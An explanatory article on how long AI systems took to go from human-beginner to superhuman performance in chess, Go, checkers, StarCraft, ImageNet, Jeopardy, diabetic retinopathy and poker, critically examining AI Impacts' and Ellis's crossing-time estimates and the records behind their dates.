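# How long AI took to cross the range of human skill: what the cross-domain collections show

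## What does it mean to time AI's passage through the human range?

The crossing time of a task is the number of years AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to a level above the best human. In chess, the usual example, computers played about as well as a beginner in the 1950s and better than anyone alive by the mid-2000s, so the crossing took roughly half a century. Since 2015, several researchers have worked out crossing times for other games, image recognition, medical diagnosis and the tests that developers now give to language models. Crossing times are relevant to whether AI that has just become passable at some kind of work will stay near human level for decades or soon overtake the best specialists.

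### Three phases

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, splits the history of computer chess into three phases, and the same split works for any task. The first phase runs from the first program that could attempt the task to the first that did it as well as a human beginner. The second runs from there to the first program that did it better than the best human. The third is the superhuman phase, which may have no end.

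The human range is the span of skill that AI covers in the middle phase. Its entry date is the year AI first performed at the level chosen as the bottom of the range, and its exit date is the year AI first performed better than the level chosen as the top. Then

crossing time = exit date − entry date.

The unit is the calendar year, so a year in which nobody worked on the problem counts as much as a year in which a large company assigned its best engineers to it.

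### Elo ratings, and chess as a worked case

To say when a program reached "beginner" or passed "the best human", one needs a scale with both people and programs on it. Chess has had one for decades. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. As Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, explained, the system converts the difference between two players' ratings into the score that each should expect against the other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the form now standard, which the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) course notes derive, a player with a rating lead of D has the expected score

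E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Suppose a player rated 1,700 meets one rated 1,500. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, which matters because evenly matched players rated 2,500 or more draw about half their games, as Berg (2020) found in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score rises to 0.91, or about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

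Only differences between ratings are meaningful on the Elo scale. Elo called the number for any given skill level entirely arbitrary, and kept 2,000 for a strong club player because chess federations were used to it. He divided the scale above and below that into 200-point classes, with novices below 1,200 and world championship contenders above 2,600.

For chess, AI Impacts put the bottom of the human range at 800 and the top at 2,882, the highest rating any person had reached (Magnus Carlsen, in 2014). The span is 2,082 points, a little over ten of Elo's classes. Taken literally, the formula implies that the beginner would score one point against Carlsen in about 160,000 games. This gives an idea of the size of the gap, but the figure is unreliable because the formula was never meant for such mismatches, and Berg found that weaker players do somewhat better against much stronger ones than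 it predicts.

The first complete chess program dates from 1957 and seems to have played at a rating of around 800, though the evidence is thin. The first phase, reaching beginner level, therefore took almost no time once a machine could play a whole game. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above every human rating then or since, so the crossing took 49 years. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, and AI Impacts knew of no upper limit on how well programs could play.

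### Both ends are choices

The bottom of the human range in chess could be set somewhere other than 800. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1,000, and Elo's own novice class extends to 1,200. A beginner might be someone who learned the rules this morning or someone who has played casually for a year, and a program may have needed years to get from the first level to the second.

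The top of the human range is also hard to define. Many people would date the end of the human era in chess to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. AI Impacts chose a date nine years later, when chess programs' ratings passed the best human rating on record, reasoning that winning one match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Using the best human rating is complicated by the fact that people now learn from chess programs. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero, and AI Impacts thought it likely that the human record would be lower if chess programs did not exist.

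In Go, the East Asian board game, the crossing time ranges from six months to more than thirty years, depending on the start and end points chosen. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up through the amateur dan grades to 9 professional dan. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years from the bottom of that ladder to superhuman play, ending in 2017. The crossing took about twenty years if it is measured from 1997, when the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start, to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It took six months if it is measured from September 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional on even terms, and ends with the Lee Sedol match. All three figures are correct, so a crossing time means very little unless its start and end points are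 given.

Outside games, the top of the range is often not a champion. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AI Impacts (2020) timed AI from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. In another field, its range stops at a high professional level. Ellis took up an AI Impacts prompt that asked for two times, from the worst performance to average human skill and from average to superhuman. "Average" also has to be defined, because the average person does not play Go, and the average Go player is well above a beginner.

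### Benchmarks and human baselines

Most tasks have no opponents or rating list, so researchers give every AI system the same benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In ImageNet, for example, the program assigns a label to each photograph, and its score is the share it gets right. To compare these scores with human skill, someone must also give the test to people. The score of a stated group of people is the human baseline. Where researchers have tested several groups, such as average adults and domain experts, each group's score can serve as a threshold, or human tier, and AI can cross the tiers one after another.

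This makes the dates easier to read off than in chess, but it makes the ends of the human range less reliable. A baseline depends on who sat the test, how much they practised and how hard they tried. A test also has a maximum score, which chess apparently lacks, so a system that scores close to the maximum may have no room left to show that it is better than the best people.

### Where the question came from

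Interest in crossing times grew out of an argument about how to draw the scale of intelligence. In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky instead drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all towards the left, the last two almost touching, and a long empty stretch to the right for minds that do not exist yet. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already seen the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off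 to the right.

The essay is about distances between minds, and getting from there to a forecast about time takes further steps, which AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out. If two brains are close in design, then perhaps it takes little engineering effort to get from a machine that matches one to a machine that matches the other. If the effort is small, progress near human level will look very fast. Each step can fail on its own. AI Impacts objected that harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ noticeably in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. On this view, neither the similarity of human brains nor the spread of human talent is much evidence of how long engineers will need.

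Katja Grace of AI Impacts already had doubts that AI would rise quickly from human-level to vastly superhuman. In October 2014, in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, she laid out his argument for such a rise in ten steps and said she did not think it held. Bostrom's argument relied largely on AI improving itself. The passage from ordinary to outstanding human ability was a narrower question, and there was some historical evidence on it.

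Grace examined that history in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (21 January 2015). Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and programs for Go, backgammon and poker seemed to have improved in a similar way. Progress in machine translation and automated driving was harder to measure but also looked gradual. The clear cases of quick passage were mostly narrow or easy tasks, such as arithmetic. Grace inferred that general AI would probably need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. A general system should not cross the human range much faster than a chess program if its ability is the sum of many skills that each cross the range gradually and at different times.

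The post also gave reasons for caution. Board games resemble one another, so they could all be exceptions. And the way the old programs gained strength might not carry over to a different kind of AI. Chess programs improved by only 30 to 60 Elo points each time the hardware doubled, whereas Grace roughly estimated that human brains would gain 300 points per doubling in size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so those seven correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, that comes to about 300 points. Grace called each of the correlations problematic, and the calculation also extends them far beyond any measured brain. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, an AI built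 like a human brain could cross the range faster than chess programs did.

Two years later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander took up the dispute on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument "really convincing", had imagined an AI reaching the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day, and had cited Go's final six months as support. But Alexander also found Grace's longer record very convincing overall, and spent the rest of the essay trying to explain how both could be right. One suggestion was that people might be bad at chess because their brains did not evolve for it, so that a weak player uses very little of what the brain can do. But brains are well suited to driving, and self-driving cars had seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another suggestion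 was that a program far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others might average out to a human level, though Alexander still found it odd that the average landed inside the human range so often. Alexander finally suggested that the range is immense, mainly for want of a better explanation.

A comment under Grace's post offers a more ordinary explanation. The gap between a chess beginner and a champion reflects both general ability and chess practice. The commenter compared it with a language model trained on general text and then trained further to answer questions about British history. The further training might raise the model's score by as much as twenty years of AI progress would, but that gain wouldn't measure the gap between two general models. Similarly, the best chess players may simply be much better trained. The commenter would have preferred to hold training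 constant and vary only general ability, and suspected that games such as chess become popular partly because practice improves people's play so much.

The objection weakens the inference from 49 years of chess to the time between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one, though it doesn't change the calculated crossing times. AI Impacts acknowledged this weakness when it said that training effects might be smaller for general intelligence than for board games. Raising the bottom of the range would partly answer the objection. Starting with a strong club player, rated 2,000, instead of a beginner would shrink the chess range from 2,082 points to 882. Training would still differ across that range, because a club player has practised far less than a world champion, and ratings don't record hours of practice.

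## What did the first task-by-task collections find?

AI Impacts twice looked for crossing times beyond chess. By January 2015 it had listed five cases on its page about the range of human intelligence, and between 2018 and 2020 its researchers wrote up six tasks on separate pages. Asher Ellis's later project, which began from an AI Impacts prompt, added poker and several tasks outside games. The published durations run from three years to about fifty, but they do not all cover the same range of skill. One is also half as long as its own dates imply.

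### Five cases in 2015

The 2015 list contained the relevant cases that AI Impacts knew of, with no selection rule, and three of the five were board games. Chess programs had taken roughly forty years to go from an Elo rating of 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs had covered most of the distance from beginner to top professional in about 25 years. For checkers, AI Impacts had only two dates: 1952, when a program could challenge a respectable amateur, and 1994, when the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

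The fourth case was physical manipulation, such as grasping objects with a robot hand. AI Impacts had not investigated it much. Its impression was that robots were at the slow and fumbling end of the human range on some tasks, and that nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon. It also cited an estimate by Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping had come less than one per cent of the way to human level in twenty years. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a robot that far below human level has not entered the human range. Either way, the case had no exit date and therefore no crossing time.

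The last case was *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, for which AI Impacts estimated a crossing of at least a decade. From the whole list, it concluded that going from low-level to top-level human performance "appears to take on the order of decades". Only the three board games supported that conclusion with observed dates, and AI Impacts acknowledged that it relied heavily on them. It left out Texas hold'em poker, arithmetic and constraint satisfaction because it had not looked into them enough. Arithmetic, at least, would have counted against the conclusion, since Grace listed it that same month among the skills in which machines had crossed the human range quickly.

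### The Jeopardy estimate

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to answer general-knowledge clues and lose money for wrong answers. In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson played the show's two most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

AI Impacts used a chart from *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). It covers nearly 2,000 old games and plots the share of clues each winner answered against the share of those answers that were right. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. During his streak of 74 wins in 2004, Jennings answered 62 per cent on average and got 92 per cent of those right. The same chart has curves for successive versions of Watson from December 2007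 to April 2010. At the end of 2008, when Watson attempted 70 per cent of the clues, it got about 70 per cent of those right. By 2010 it got about 85 per cent right at the same rate of attempts. AI Impacts concluded that Watson had taken two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to past the world champion.

The rest of the decade is an assumption. AI Impacts did not know how far a *Jeopardy!* champion stands above a beginner, but said it would be surprised if the distance were less than four times the one Watson had covered, "given the situation in other games". At Watson's pace, four such distances would take 8 to 12 years. Adding the two or three years that IBM recorded gives 10 to 15 years, so the minimum is about a decade.

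The multiple of four came from other games, so the result is not independent evidence that *Jeopardy!* resembles them. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but Ferrucci and colleagues described some early jumps, then steady small gains, then a slowdown in 2010 as the remaining problems became harder or more specialised. If gains came more easily at low levels, AI would have needed less time to cross the bottom of the range than the multiple implies.

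IBM's starting point suggests a much shorter crossing. Before designing Watson, the team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT, a question-answering system that four people had been developing for six years. PIQUANT got 13 per cent of a sample of 500 clues right, and 47 per cent of the few it was most confident about. The team acknowledged that more tuning would have helped. IBM did not report how ordinary viewers would do on the same clues, but if a casual viewer would have beaten 13 per cent, AI entered the human range after that test and left it by February 2011. Welty, a member of the team, dated the start of the progress chart to June 2007 in his talk *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, so the crossing would have taken less than four years. If a beginner is instead someone who would have scored below PIQUANT, AI entered the range at an unknown date before 2007.

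The exit date is also imprecise. Ferrucci and colleagues warned before the match that a small number of games would not be a meaningful test of question answering, because lucky draws and large bets can decide the winner. Their chart also measured humans and Watson differently, since human winners could answer only the clues on which they buzzed first, while Watson's curves did not account for the buzzer. In practice games against former contestants in 2010, Watson won 64 per cent, and its makers did not yet think it was ready for the best players.

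### Six pages, 2018 to 2020

The later pages state their start and end points more carefully, but their evidence varies a good deal. Grace wrote the three on board games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), on checkers, takes most of its data from Wikipedia. Grace found several discrepancies there and described what remained as "somewhat unreliable". The chess and Go pages also rely on Wikipedia, and on unsourced or informally estimated figures for the early programs.

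Rick Korzekwa wrote the pages on a video game and on image recognition. His *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) takes its entry date from private conversations and its exit date from an announcement by DeepMind. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) combines published results for the programs with a small test that AI Impacts ran on its own staff and friends. The oldest of the six pages, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018), covers an eye disease and draws on medical papers.

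| Task | Entry rule | Exit rule | Dates | Published duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program rated about 800 Elo | A program rated above the highest human rating on record | 1957 to 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | A program stronger than a human beginner | A program likely to beat the top-ranked player more often than not | Before 1987 to 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | A program at least as good as a beginner | A program about as good as the world champion | About 1956 (before 1961) to 1994 | About 38 years; more than 33 |
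| StarCraft | A program able to beat someone who has just learned the game | A program that beats a strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Fewer errors than the median of five untrained volunteers | Fewer errors than the better of two trained annotators | 2012 to 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | The first automatic system, already just below expert level | A system level with ophthalmologists, or slightly better | 1996 to 2016 | "Around ten years" |

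Only the board-game ranges run from roughly a beginner to roughly the best player in the world. The StarCraft range stops at a strong professional, the ImageNet range stops at one practised annotator, and the retinopathy range starts and ends at similar levels of skill. So the table doesn't show that AI crossed the human range in image recognition sixteen times faster than in chess. A fair comparison would have to end the chess range at a person with a few hours' training, or the ImageNet range at the world's best image labeller.

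As of late 2026, AI Impacts has barely changed the collection in years. The listed date of the last update is January 2021 for the retinopathy page, and 8 March 2021 for the board-game pages, the ImageNet page, and the wiki copy of the StarCraft page by Korzekwa (2020). AI Impacts last changed its page on the range of human intelligence in September 2023. The current version of the collection's index, *Range of human performance*, dates from October 2022 and is still labelled a stub. It lists the other five tasks but omits ImageNet, where AI Impacts found the shortest crossing.

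### StarCraft

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. The game came out in 1998 with a built-in computer opponent, which could see information normally hidden from a player, so Korzekwa needed a program that played under ordinary conditions. People who write programs for StarCraft tournaments gave him the impression that a program able to beat a recent learner could have been written from the start, though he called this uncertain. The entry date of 1998 is therefore when such a program was probably feasible, rather than the date of an actual win.

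The exit date is 19 December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa's summary table labelled the crossing "beginner to superhuman", but in the text he claimed only that AlphaStar had reached a broadly high professional level. AI Impacts used the more modest wording in its one-line summary. The win doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the twelve players ranked above Komincz, and Komincz himself might have done better over a longer series. On the evidence given, AI had not left the human range by 2018, so the crossing took longer than the published figure by an unknown amount.

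The figure is also about 21 years only if counted in months; by the calendar-year rule it is 20. More seriously, the two dates belong to different games. The conversations about early programs concerned Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. In StarCraft II alone, AI took at most eight years to get from the beginner level to Komincz's.

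AlphaStar's standing also depended on its speed. Korzekwa noted that it would compare less favourably with people if it could not issue commands faster than a human hand can. The date when AI left the human range could therefore differ depending on whether the contest tested strategy alone or speed as well.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Researchers score doctors and programs on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they flag, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. There is usually no independent test of who is right, so researchers pool the opinions of several experts and grade each individual against the group.

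Johnson averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists from several studies and got a sensitivity of 82 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The first automatic system that Johnson found, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4 per cent and a specificity of 83.5 per cent. It missed fewer diseased eyes than the average specialist but wrongly flagged more than three times as many healthy ones. In late 2016 a Google system performed about as well as eight ophthalmologists who had graded the same images. At one setting it reached 97.5 per cent sensitivity and 93.4 per cent specificity.

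Johnson summed this up as "around ten years" from just below expert level to slightly superhuman, but the dates, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. Johnson gave no calculation for the shorter figure. The closest interval among the dates mentioned is the nine years from a 2007 system to Google's, but the 2007 system had a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 77 per cent, both lower than the 1996 figures.

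The words "slightly superhuman" are also doubtful. At the quoted setting, Google's system beat the 14 specialists' average on sensitivity but fell just short of it on specificity. Raising the system's threshold for flagging a case would have traded some of its large lead on sensitivity for better specificity, so it may well have been able to beat the average on both, but Johnson quoted no figures that show this. Even then, it would have beaten the average specialist, not necessarily the best one.

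Performance did not improve steadily over the twenty years. A 2013 system had 97 per cent sensitivity but only 59 per cent specificity, and a 2016 system had 94 per cent and 72 per cent. The results vary partly because some teams tested for any sign of the disease and others only for cases serious enough to refer. Johnson's page shows that AI spent a long time near the top of the human range, but it gives no date for when AI reached a beginner's level, because Johnson had no score for a medical student or a layperson.

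### Ellis's project and limit hold'em

In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Ellis tried to answer the AI Impacts prompt for five tasks. The latest dated case is from 2021. Korzekwa was one of the project's two mentors, so the work was not fully independent of the earlier collection.

The clearest result came from limit hold'em, the form of Texas hold'em poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In 1997 researchers at the University of Alberta built Loki, which estimated how likely its hand was to be the best and played "better than average". In 2007 the university's Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six. In January 2015 the university produced Cepheus, which Ellis described as unbeatable. Measuring from Loki to Cepheus, Ellis found that AI took 18 years to go from above average to superhuman.

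Being unbeatable is a much stricter standard than being better than the best human. Some program probably passed the best players between Polaris and Cepheus, which would mean the crossing took 10 to 18 years. The start and end of the crossing also involve different numbers of players, because Loki played against several opponents at once and Cepheus solved the two-player game. Ellis's history suggests later exit dates for other forms of hold'em. In no-limit play, where players choose how much to bet, Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

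Ellis's figure of 18 years excludes the part of the range below average. An earlier program, Mike Caro's ORAC, seems to have played better than a first-time player in 1983 and 1984. It lost most of its games against champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker, however, and nobody officially documented its strength. If ORAC had reached beginner level by then, the crossing in hold'em took at least 23 years if it ended with Polaris, or at least 31 if it ended with Cepheus. Either figure would be close to the crossing times for the board games.

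The weak evidence about ORAC is typical of the problem that made Ellis change the project's aim. Developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. They had little reason to record when a program could beat an ordinary player, so the evidence for the lower end of the skill range is mostly impressions rather than the dated matches available for the top. In other tasks, Ellis found that people and machines differed more in kind than in degree. Ellis therefore turned to studying the strengths of each, their typical errors, and whether AI would replace people or assist them.

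The remaining durations show why that was sensible. For summarising text, Ellis gave 14 years from beginner to average, 2005 to 2019. But the 2005 program picked out existing sentences and the 2019 program, Google's PEGASUS, wrote new ones, so the task changed between the two dates. For visual art, Ellis gave seven years from above average to superhuman, 2014 to 2021, but wrote that comparing AI with people was difficult because people still helped make the images. For dexterity, Ellis found no date at which robots had reached even beginner level, whereas in 2015 AI Impacts had thought they were already within the human range on some tasks.

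### ImageNet, timed twice

AI Impacts and Ellis both timed how long AI took to cross the human range on ImageNet, using largely the same published results. In the version of the test they used, a program picks five of 1,000 possible labels for each photograph and scores a point if one of the five is correct. The best program in the first annual contest, in 2010, was wrong on 28 per cent of the images.

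To find a beginner's score, AI Impacts' staff and a few friends, five people in all, took the test. Their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 per cent, with a median of 81 per cent, or 19 per cent wrong. They were not a random sample, and with no time limit, each stopped when they ran out of patience. AlexNet, a neural network, was the first contest entry to beat their median, with 15.3 per cent wrong in 2012. Ellis and a separate AI Impacts (2020) study of sudden jumps in progress both gave 16.4 per cent for AlexNet. Teams could enter several variants of a network, and both figures beat the volunteers' median.

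For the top of the range, AI Impacts used two annotators who had studied the categories and practised on several hundred images. The better one got 5.1 per cent wrong on a sample of 1,500. A Microsoft network got about 4.5 per cent wrong in 2015, and AI Impacts set the exit date at that year. Ellis instead used 5.1 per cent as the score of an average human. He defined a beginner as making about twice as many errors, and a superhuman program as making about half as many.

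| Level | AI Impacts | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 19 per cent wrong: 2012 | About 10 per cent wrong: 2013 |
| Average | Not used | 5.1 per cent wrong: 2015 |
| Superhuman | Better than 5.1 per cent wrong: 2015 | About 2.5 per cent wrong: 2017 |
| Beginner to superhuman | 3 years | 4 years |

Neither scheme measured the best a person could do. AI Impacts pointed out that labelling ImageNet photographs is not a popular pastime, so nobody knows what a talented and highly trained person would score. The annotator's own score is also uncertain. With 1,500 images, an error rate of 5.1 per cent has a standard error of

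√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057,

or just under 0.6 percentage points. The annotator's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 per cent, which means that 4.5 per cent was not clearly better. Microsoft reached 3.6 per cent in December 2015, however, so the exit date survives this objection. A reader of Ellis's post raised one that is harder to answer. People wrote the labels, and about 6 per cent of them are wrong, so a perfect score would mean agreeing with the labellers even where they were mistaken.

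The choice of beginner also matters. By 2011, programs had matched the weakest of the five volunteers, who got 26 per cent wrong. AlexNet still fell short of the strongest, who got 11 per cent wrong, so using that volunteer as the beginner moves the entry date to 2013 or 2014. With an exit date of either 2015 or 2017, the crossing took between one year and six. Even six years is far shorter than the board-game crossings. Go programs spent so long at amateur level that the choice of beginner changes the length of the crossing by decades. On ImageNet, the best error rate fell from 28 per cent to under 4 in five years, so any reasonable choice of beginner and expert within that range gives a short crossing.

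## How is the year of reaching a human level fixed from old records?

People have to work out the year AI reached a given human level from records made at the time or memories recalled decades later. A match report, a rating list and a programmer's recollection are evidence of different things, and choosing one over another can move the date by ten years. Even for chess, which is well documented, estimates of how long AI took to cross the range of human skill run from 30 to 56 years, depending on which records one accepts.

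### What each kind of record proves

A single win does not show that a program has reached its opponent's level. By 1989 two leading grandmasters, Portisch and Larsen, had each lost to a computer, as an interviewer reminded Kasparov in an exchange reprinted in *Chess and Computers*. But in *Man vs Machine*, the statistician Sonas (2003) estimated that top grandmasters were still about 300 Elo points ahead of the best programs in the early 1990s. A program 300 points behind should score about 15 points in a hundred games, so it will occasionally beat a grandmaster.

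A match is better evidence because the players fix the number of games in advance, so nobody can pick out the one that went well. But most matches are too short to measure a program's strength reliably. In 2002 the program Junior scored 3½ out of 4 against Mikhail Gurevich, the score expected from a player rated about 2,950. Sonas (2003) noted in *Computers vs computers and humans* that nobody took that as Junior's real strength.

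A tournament rating usually covers more opponents, and their own ratings come from games against other people, so it puts the program on the human scale. The rating still depends on who the opponents were. In the summer of 2003, the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments at the same place in Argentina. The players in one were about 120 points weaker on average, so the same score gave Shredder a performance rating of about 2,620 there and 2,740 in the other. Sonas had some evidence of a general pattern in which the strongest programs did worse than their ratings predicted against much weaker people, and better than predicted against players above 2,600.

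Rating lists among programs are based on far more games. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose list is the source of Rybka's 2,902 rating, had used over 90,000 games by 250 computers by January 2003, according to ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003). Those games are excellent evidence of which programs are stronger than others, but only weak evidence of how a program would do against a person.

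The weakest record is a developer's later estimate. ChessBase quotes Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the 1960s program MacHack VI, recalling a best tournament performance of 1,820 and an official rating that he believed was 1,523. The program's first official rating was 1,239. All three numbers may be correct, since the program kept improving, but someone compiling dates from the recollection alone can't tell which year its ratings belong to.

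### Conditions that move a date

Programs overtook people at fast chess first. *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), a post on a computer-chess forum, recalls that Kasparov lost to the program Genius in London in 1994, at 25 minutes a side. A version of Genius had led the Swedish rating list at the end of 1993 with only 2,235 at normal tournament speed. A compiler who accepts any win over the world champion would date the exit from the human range three years before Deep Blue, using a program rated some 600 points below Kasparov's peak.

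The year also depends on the hardware used. Shredder 7.0 had a Swedish rating of 2,768 on one machine and 2,697 on a slower one, according to ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings*. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, put the Swedish list's usual rate of improvement at 70 points a year, 40 from hardware and 30 from software, so the gap between the two machines equaled about a year of improvement. Hardware varied much more in Go. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips eleven months later, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. No fixed correction for hardware would work in Go, because programs gained little from extra computing power from about 2000 to 2006.

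The format of the event can favour either side. Sonas found that computers scored better against people as a one-on-one match went on, but not as a tournament went on, and thought fatigue was the most likely reason. A long match may therefore give an earlier exit date than a tournament. Exhibition rules can have the opposite effect. A reader of *Man vs Machine* complained that organisers often let the human consult a machine overnight or even during play, and that Junior's human team, not Junior, accepted a draw from Kasparov in 2003.

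Opponents who have never played a program are easier for it to beat than those who have studied it. The Swedish association discarded some of its older games against people because it believed players had since learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. A date based on a program's first public appearance therefore tends to be too early.

Private tests are the hardest to use. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that no program could beat even a child of ten, visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and lost to the chess program MacHack. The game became famous, but Dreyfus had no rating, so the result can't be placed on a scale. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an article based partly on interviews with MacHack's developer, Richard Greenblatt, reports that he later remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player.

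### When did chess programs reach beginner level?

AI Impacts took its entry date of 1957 from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but could not find the source of its numbers. The caption in Moravec's *Robot* (1998) gives 1956 for the rating of 800, which it labels "infant". AI Impacts read the point on the graph as 1957 and matched it to the first complete chess program, which Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM.

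A chart by L. Stephen Coles in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's shows a machine rated above 1,000 around 1950, again without a source. It is hard to see which machine that could be. Alan Turing's program, from about 1951, existed only on paper and lost its one recorded game to a colleague in 1952, according to *a short history of computer chess*. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's figure because he seemed more reliable and his later entry date avoids exaggerating how long the crossing took.

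The first record with named opponents and an official rating comes from January 1967, when MacHack VI entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in Boston. The program ran on a room-sized computer at MIT, connected by telephone line to a teletype beside the board. *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (Chess for All Ages, 2017) reprints the tournament director's report from the magazine *Chess Life*. MacHack drew one game and lost four, which gave it a provisional rating of 1,239, and the director called the program a beginner.

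The draw is doubtful evidence of MacHack's strength. Krakauer (2010), who followed the games from the MIT laboratory, recalled in the memoir *Mac Hack VI competes* that the programmers offered the draw. The opponent accepted, perhaps thinking a computer would be strong in the endgame, though MacHack played endgames badly. Greenblatt told Krakauer that the team was wary of "counting" the game too much. The programmers might also change the search settings when the program ran short of time, and Krakauer thought they sometimes improved the code between days of play. Yet the rating depends heavily on the half point from the draw. A player who loses every game has no finite rating under the Elo formula, because any sufficiently low rating would fit the results.

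The later results from 1967 are much firmer. billwall's *MacHack Attack* reports that MacHack beat a player rated 1,510 in the spring and by the end of the year had won 3 games, drawn 3 and lost 12 in four tournaments. Someone rated 800 would expect fewer than two points in a hundred games against an opponent rated 1,510. The United States Chess Federation listed the program at 1,338 in June and 1,493 later in the year, both provisional ratings based on 10 to 24 games. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1,400 for the same year. With a threshold of 800, the choice among these ratings doesn't affect the entry date. With a threshold of 1,500, roughly the average American tournament player's rating, the entry date would be 1968, when MacHack reached 1,529.

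So a program reached the level of a beginner rated 800 by 1967 at the latest, and some program may have got there earlier. According to billwall, Alan Kotok's program at MIT could beat beginners by 1962, but nobody gave it a rating. *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Kuck, 1968), a review of Greenblatt's paper, describes the earlier "successful" programs as playing a scaled-down game, parts of the game, or a weak game overall. Any of those descriptions could fit a program just above or just below 800.

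### When did they pass the best players?

AI Impacts has used two exit dates. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997 marks the point at which computer chess became superhuman. The page on crossing times waits for Rybka in 2006. Combining these with the possible entry dates gives the following crossing times, in years:

| Entry date | Evidence for it | Exit in 1997 | Exit in 2006 |
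|---|---|---|---|
| About 1950 | Coles's unsourced chart, above 1,000 | 47 | 56 |
| 1957 | Moravec's unsourced graph, about 800 | 40 | 49 |
| 1962 | Kotok's unrated program beats beginners | 35 | 44 |
| 1967 | MacHack's first tournament rating, 1,239 | 30 | 39 |

Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. Turning the Elo formula round, a score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of

D = 400 × log₁₀(3.5 / 2.5) ≈ 58 points.

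Six games are far too few to establish a 58-point lead. If the two sides were exactly equal and drew half their games, as in Berg's data, each would win a six-game match about 39 per cent of the time, and the remaining matches would be tied. Under a similar model, a machine 100 points weaker than Kasparov would still win about one match in ten. Putting the 58-point lead two standard errors above zero would take about 70 games at the same scoring rate.

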